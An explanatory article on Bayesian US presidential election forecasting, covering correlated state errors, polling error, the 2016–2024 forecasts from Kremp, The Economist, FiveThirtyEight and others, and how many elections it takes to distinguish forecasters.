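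Here μ is true opinion, which follows a random walk backwards from election day, T. In June, many random steps separate the latest polls from November, so the forecast stays close to the fundamentals. By late October, it depends mostly on the polls. The three Σ matrices set how strongly changes in opinion and errors are correlated across states, so the model can estimate opinion in a state that nobody has polled for weeks.

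The house effect is a pollster's usual lean. Kremp estimated that Rasmussen's polls favoured Trump by 2.4 points and Saint Leo University's favoured Clinton by 2.6. These estimates come from comparing pollsters with one another, so they can't reveal an error that all pollsters share, which the term e represents. Nobody can measure that error until officials count the votes, so the width of the final interval depends largely on how big the forecaster assumes it is.

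### Why shared errors matter

Suppose a candidate has an 80% chance in each of five states and needs to win only one of them. The chance of losing all five depends on the correlation between the errors:

| Correlation between states | Chance of losing all five |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.75 | 6% |
| 1 (fully shared) | 20% |

Kremp used a correlation between states of 0.75 for future changes in opinion and 0.7 for polling errors. A model that treated the states as independent would make the leading candidate look almost certain to win.

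Setting the correlations between states too low can also make state forecasts too uncertain. With 50 equal-sized states, the national standard deviation is the state standard deviation multiplied by √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/50), where ρ is the correlation. To get a national standard deviation of 3 points, a forecaster needs a state standard deviation of 3.2 points if ρ is 0.9, but 5.4 points if ρ is 0.3.

In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) suspected this fault in the forecast from FiveThirtyEight, the site Nate Silver founded. Its 95% interval for Joe Biden's share in Florida ran from 42% to 60%. The forecast also gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the election if he won California, although he would almost certainly win that state only in a Republican landslide. Their own model for The Economist had once given Biden a 99% chance of winning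 the popular vote. That seemed too high, so they checked the model, found bugs in the code and raised the correlations, after which the estimate was 98%.

### How wrong polls are

In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues compared the results of 608 state-level races between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of those races. The typical error was 3.5 percentage points, about twice what the reported margins of error imply. Those margins usually account only for random variation in who is sampled.

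| Office | Typical error (root mean square) | Error from random sampling alone | 95% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator | 3.7 points | 2.0 points | 73% |
| Governor | 3.9 points | 2.1 points | 74% |
| President | 2.5 points | 2.0 points | 88% |

The factor of two therefore comes mostly from races for senator and governor. It also doesn't apply to every survey. *Survey statistics total margin of error II* (2026) cites a reader's point that small, carefully designed random samples tend to have smaller total errors than very large samples of volunteers, even though the small samples' stated margins are wider.

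Shirani-Mehr and colleagues also estimated that the polls in a given race shared an error of about 2 points on average. Averaging more polls doesn't remove this error. If the shared error and each poll's independent error both have a standard deviation of 2 points, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 2.1 points with ten polls and 2.0 with a hundred.

### Forecasts and results

The table shows final forecasts for the Democratic candidate, except where it gives a date. Margins exclude third parties, and brackets show 95% intervals. Kremp's electoral votes and margin follow from his state estimates of 3 November.

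| Year | Forecast | Chance of winning | Electoral votes | National margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Kremp | about 90% | about 310 | about +5 |
| | FiveThirtyEight | 71% | 302 | +4 |
| | **Result** | **lost** | **232** | **+2** |
| 2020 | The Economist | 97% | 356 (259 to 415) | +9 (+3 to +15) |
| | FiveThirtyEight | 89% | 348 | +8 |
| | **Result** | **won** | **306** | **+5** |
| 2024 | The Economist | 56% | 276 | – |
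| | 538, rebuilt model | 50% | about 270 | – |
| | Silver Bulletin | 50% | about 271 | – |
| | Lindsay and Allen, 1 September | 57% | 289 | – |
| | **Result** | **lost** | **226** | **−2** |

FiveThirtyEight's forecasts competed with the Bayesian ones in 2016 and 2020. Gelman and colleagues describe its procedure as not Bayesian at all, although it also combined polls and fundamentals and simulated the states together. Silver left in 2023 and took the model to his newsletter, Silver Bulletin. In *2024 presidential election model methodology update*, he calls it the same model with few changes. The site, now called 538, built a new model. The remaining forecast, *A Dynamic Forecast* by Lindsay and Allen (2024), used polls and the previous election's results.

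In 2016, Kremp's model forecast about 52.5% for Clinton in each of Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania. She received between 49.6% and 49.9%, just inside the bottom of the 95% intervals. The model gave her a 4–5% chance of losing each state. With independent errors, the chance of losing all three would have been roughly 1 in 11,000, but with a correlation of 0.75 it would have been about 1 in 70. The model accounted for the correlation between states but assumed too small a polling error. Kremp had given e a standard deviation of about 1 point, and the misses were nearly 3 points.

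*State and national presidential election forecasting model*, code published by Gelman and Heidemanns (2020), lists Brier scores for 11 forecasts of the 2016 election. The scores are for state probabilities, weighted by electoral votes, and lower is better. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.093, Kremp 0.121 and HuffPost 0.151. All three picked the right winner in 46 states, so the differences come from how confident they were. The forecaster who gave Clinton a 98% chance later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such probabilities to the public was at best a disservice.

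In 2020, The Economist's forecast picked the right winner, and its intervals contained both the electoral vote and the national vote. In *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, Gelman (2021) nonetheless puts the error near the high end of what the team had anticipated. The model allowed for polling errors of roughly 3 points in either direction. Biden got 52% of the national vote instead of the predicted 54%, and 51% in Michigan and Wisconsin instead of 54%.

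The 97% depended heavily on the width of that interval. Gelman and colleagues assume, as an approximation, that Biden needed 51.7% of the national vote to win. The Economist's final interval implies a mean of 54.4% and a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which gives:

P(Biden wins) = Φ((54.4 − 51.7) / 1.5) ≈ 97%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the chance would have been 86%. The actual vote share was at about the 8th percentile of the forecast, which is unremarkable for a single election.

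*Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) estimates that polls overstated the Democrats by about 2 points in both 2016 and 2020. In *Post election post* (2020), written the day after the 2020 election, Gelman considered several changes to the forecast, including wider intervals and a built-in shift towards the Republicans. His team had assumed that pollsters had fixed the problems of 2016. A shift would have improved the 2020 forecast, but two elections are little evidence for a lasting bias, and Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls from 1998 to 2014 had no overall lean to either party.

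The final forecasts in 2024 were close to even, and Trump won all seven swing states. If each state were an independent coin flip, the probability of that outcome would be 0.8%. If the states' forecast errors had a correlation of 0.75, it would be about 23%. The result was therefore compatible with the forecasts, but it can't be used to distinguish them from a coin flip.

A model based on presidential approval and state economies did better. It gave Kamala Harris a 25% chance of winning about 100 days before the election, according to ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race*.

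### 538's forecast for Biden

In July 2024, Biden was still in the race but behind in the polls, and Silver's model gave him roughly a one-in-four chance of winning. 538's new model, which G. Elliott Morris had built after moving from The Economist, put him slightly above 50% because it gave the fundamentals so much weight. Silver publicly criticised this and warned against strong priors when there are so few elections to learn from.

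Gelman replied in *My comments on Nate Silver's comments on the Fivethirtyeight election forecast* (2024) that they agreed on the principle but disagreed on the factual question of how far polls could still move. In *Polling averages and political forecasts* (2024), he distinguished today's polls, the polls just before the election, and the result. A forecaster who expects a large gap between today's polls and the final ones has to give today's polls less weight.

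A constructed example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the fundamentals put Biden at 51% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, while the polls have him at 48.5% with 110 days to go. Final polls have a shared error of 2 points, and opinion follows a random walk:

| Daily movement in opinion | Movement over 110 days | Weight on the polls | Expected share | Chance of winning the national vote |
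|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 points | 1.6 points | 49% | 49.8% | 45% |
| 0.4 points | 4.2 points | 22% | 50.4% | 58% |

Both forecasters follow Bayes' rule with the same polls and the same fundamentals, yet they disagree about who is ahead.

Past campaigns give some support to each side. *Whats gonna happen between now and November 5* (2024) notes that polls moved by about 3 points in the last 70 days of the 1988 campaign and 9 points in 1976. But Gelman also writes in *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) that polling has been very steady in the past several campaigns. The defence of 538's forecast is coherent, but it requires swings that recent elections haven't shown, so Silver had the better case on that evidence.

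After Biden withdrew, 538 began running separate polls and fundamentals forecasts, with 10,000 simulations each, and averaging them by stacking. The weight on polls depended on the time left before the election. Switching to stacking also affects the width of the forecast. In the first row of the table, combining the sources by Bayes' rule gives a standard deviation of 1.8 points, while an equal mixture of the two forecasts gives 2.8. The mixture treats the sources as competing forecasts, one of which may be badly wrong, whereas Bayes' rule treats them as independent measurements of the same quantity.

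Nobody can say which July forecast was right, because the 2024 Biden–Trump election never took place, but forecasts can be tested without a result. A coherent forecaster's probability shouldn't drift in a predictable direction, a condition known as the martingale property. A candidate who starts at 90% should therefore fall to 10% before election day in at most 11% of campaigns. Forecasts that swing this widely more often are overreacting to polls.

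Gelman and colleagues admit that neither The Economist's 2020 model nor FiveThirtyEight's had this property. The Economist's model, for example, used current economic conditions without forecasting how they might change by November. The Data Diary's *A forecast of the 2024 presidential election* (2024) describes an open-source model in R and Stan that begins by modeling past and future presidential approval and carries the uncertainty from each stage into the next.

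### How long it takes to tell forecasters apart

*Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) argues that there are too few elections to show which forecasters are good. FiveThirtyEight had picked the winner in three of four elections. A forecaster with the same 75% accuracy would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. It would take 2,588 years to distinguish a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives a probability of 89% from a rival who always gives 85%.

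The forecasts above illustrate the problem. The table adds up each forecaster's log scores for picking the winner (higher is better). The second column imagines that about 78,000 votes in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania had gone the other way in 2016:

| Forecasts for 2016, 2020 and 2024 | Actual results | If Clinton had won in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight, then Silver Bulletin | −2.1 | −1.1 |
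| Kremp, then The Economist | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| Coin flip | −2.1 | −2.1 |

Silver's model has done no better than a coin flip on this measure, and a tiny change in the 2016 vote would have reversed its ranking relative to the Bayesian models.

An obvious reply is that every election provides about 50 state results. Grimmer and colleagues answer with a formula for the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy after T elections in N states, where σ² is the variance of a single right-or-wrong result and ρ is the correlation between states:

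variance = σ²(1 − ρ) / (N × T) + σ²ρ / T

More states reduce only the first term. If ρ is 0.5, 50 states provide as much information as two independent ones. Grimmer and colleagues also simulated elections from FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model, so that its forecast was correct by construction. Even with Brier scores for every state, distinguishing that forecast from four rivals took 56 to 88 years of simulated elections.

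They also found that neither polls nor fundamentals were clearly more accurate. From 2008 to 2020, the average error in the national vote was 0.9 points for poll-based forecasts and 1.0 for fundamentals-based ones. That comparison favors the fundamentals, because it averages 10 to 16 fundamentals-based forecasts each year before scoring them, which lets their errors cancel out, but scores each poll-based forecast individually.

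Gelman and colleagues accept much of this argument. They point out that a 1-in-20 event should happen only once in 80 years of presidential elections, so nobody can check 95% intervals directly. But they recommend judging models by their forecasts of vote share, because a model deserves little credit for naming the winner of a landslide or a near-tie.

Vote shares can expose large faults fairly quickly. As with overconfident neural posteriors, claiming half the true standard deviation worsens the log score by an average of 0.81 per forecast, so after five elections the typical evidence against such a narrow interval is about 56 to 1. But if the true standard deviation is 2.5 points and the forecaster claims 2, evidence that strong would take about 70 elections, or 280 years, to accumulate. Grimmer and colleagues are therefore right about the differences between competent models, but their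 argument doesn't extend to a badly overconfident one.

Forecasting methods can also be tested on races for Congress and governor. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024), for example, evaluates one approach on presidential, Senate and governor races from 2004 to 2022. Grimmer and colleagues object that skill in one kind of race may not carry over to another. The polling data partly support this objection, since Senate polls have much larger errors than presidential polls. Races held on the same day also share polling errors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found that polls for different offices in the same state tend to miss in the same direction. A midterm election is more informative than extra races in a presidential year because its shared polling error is at least partly new.
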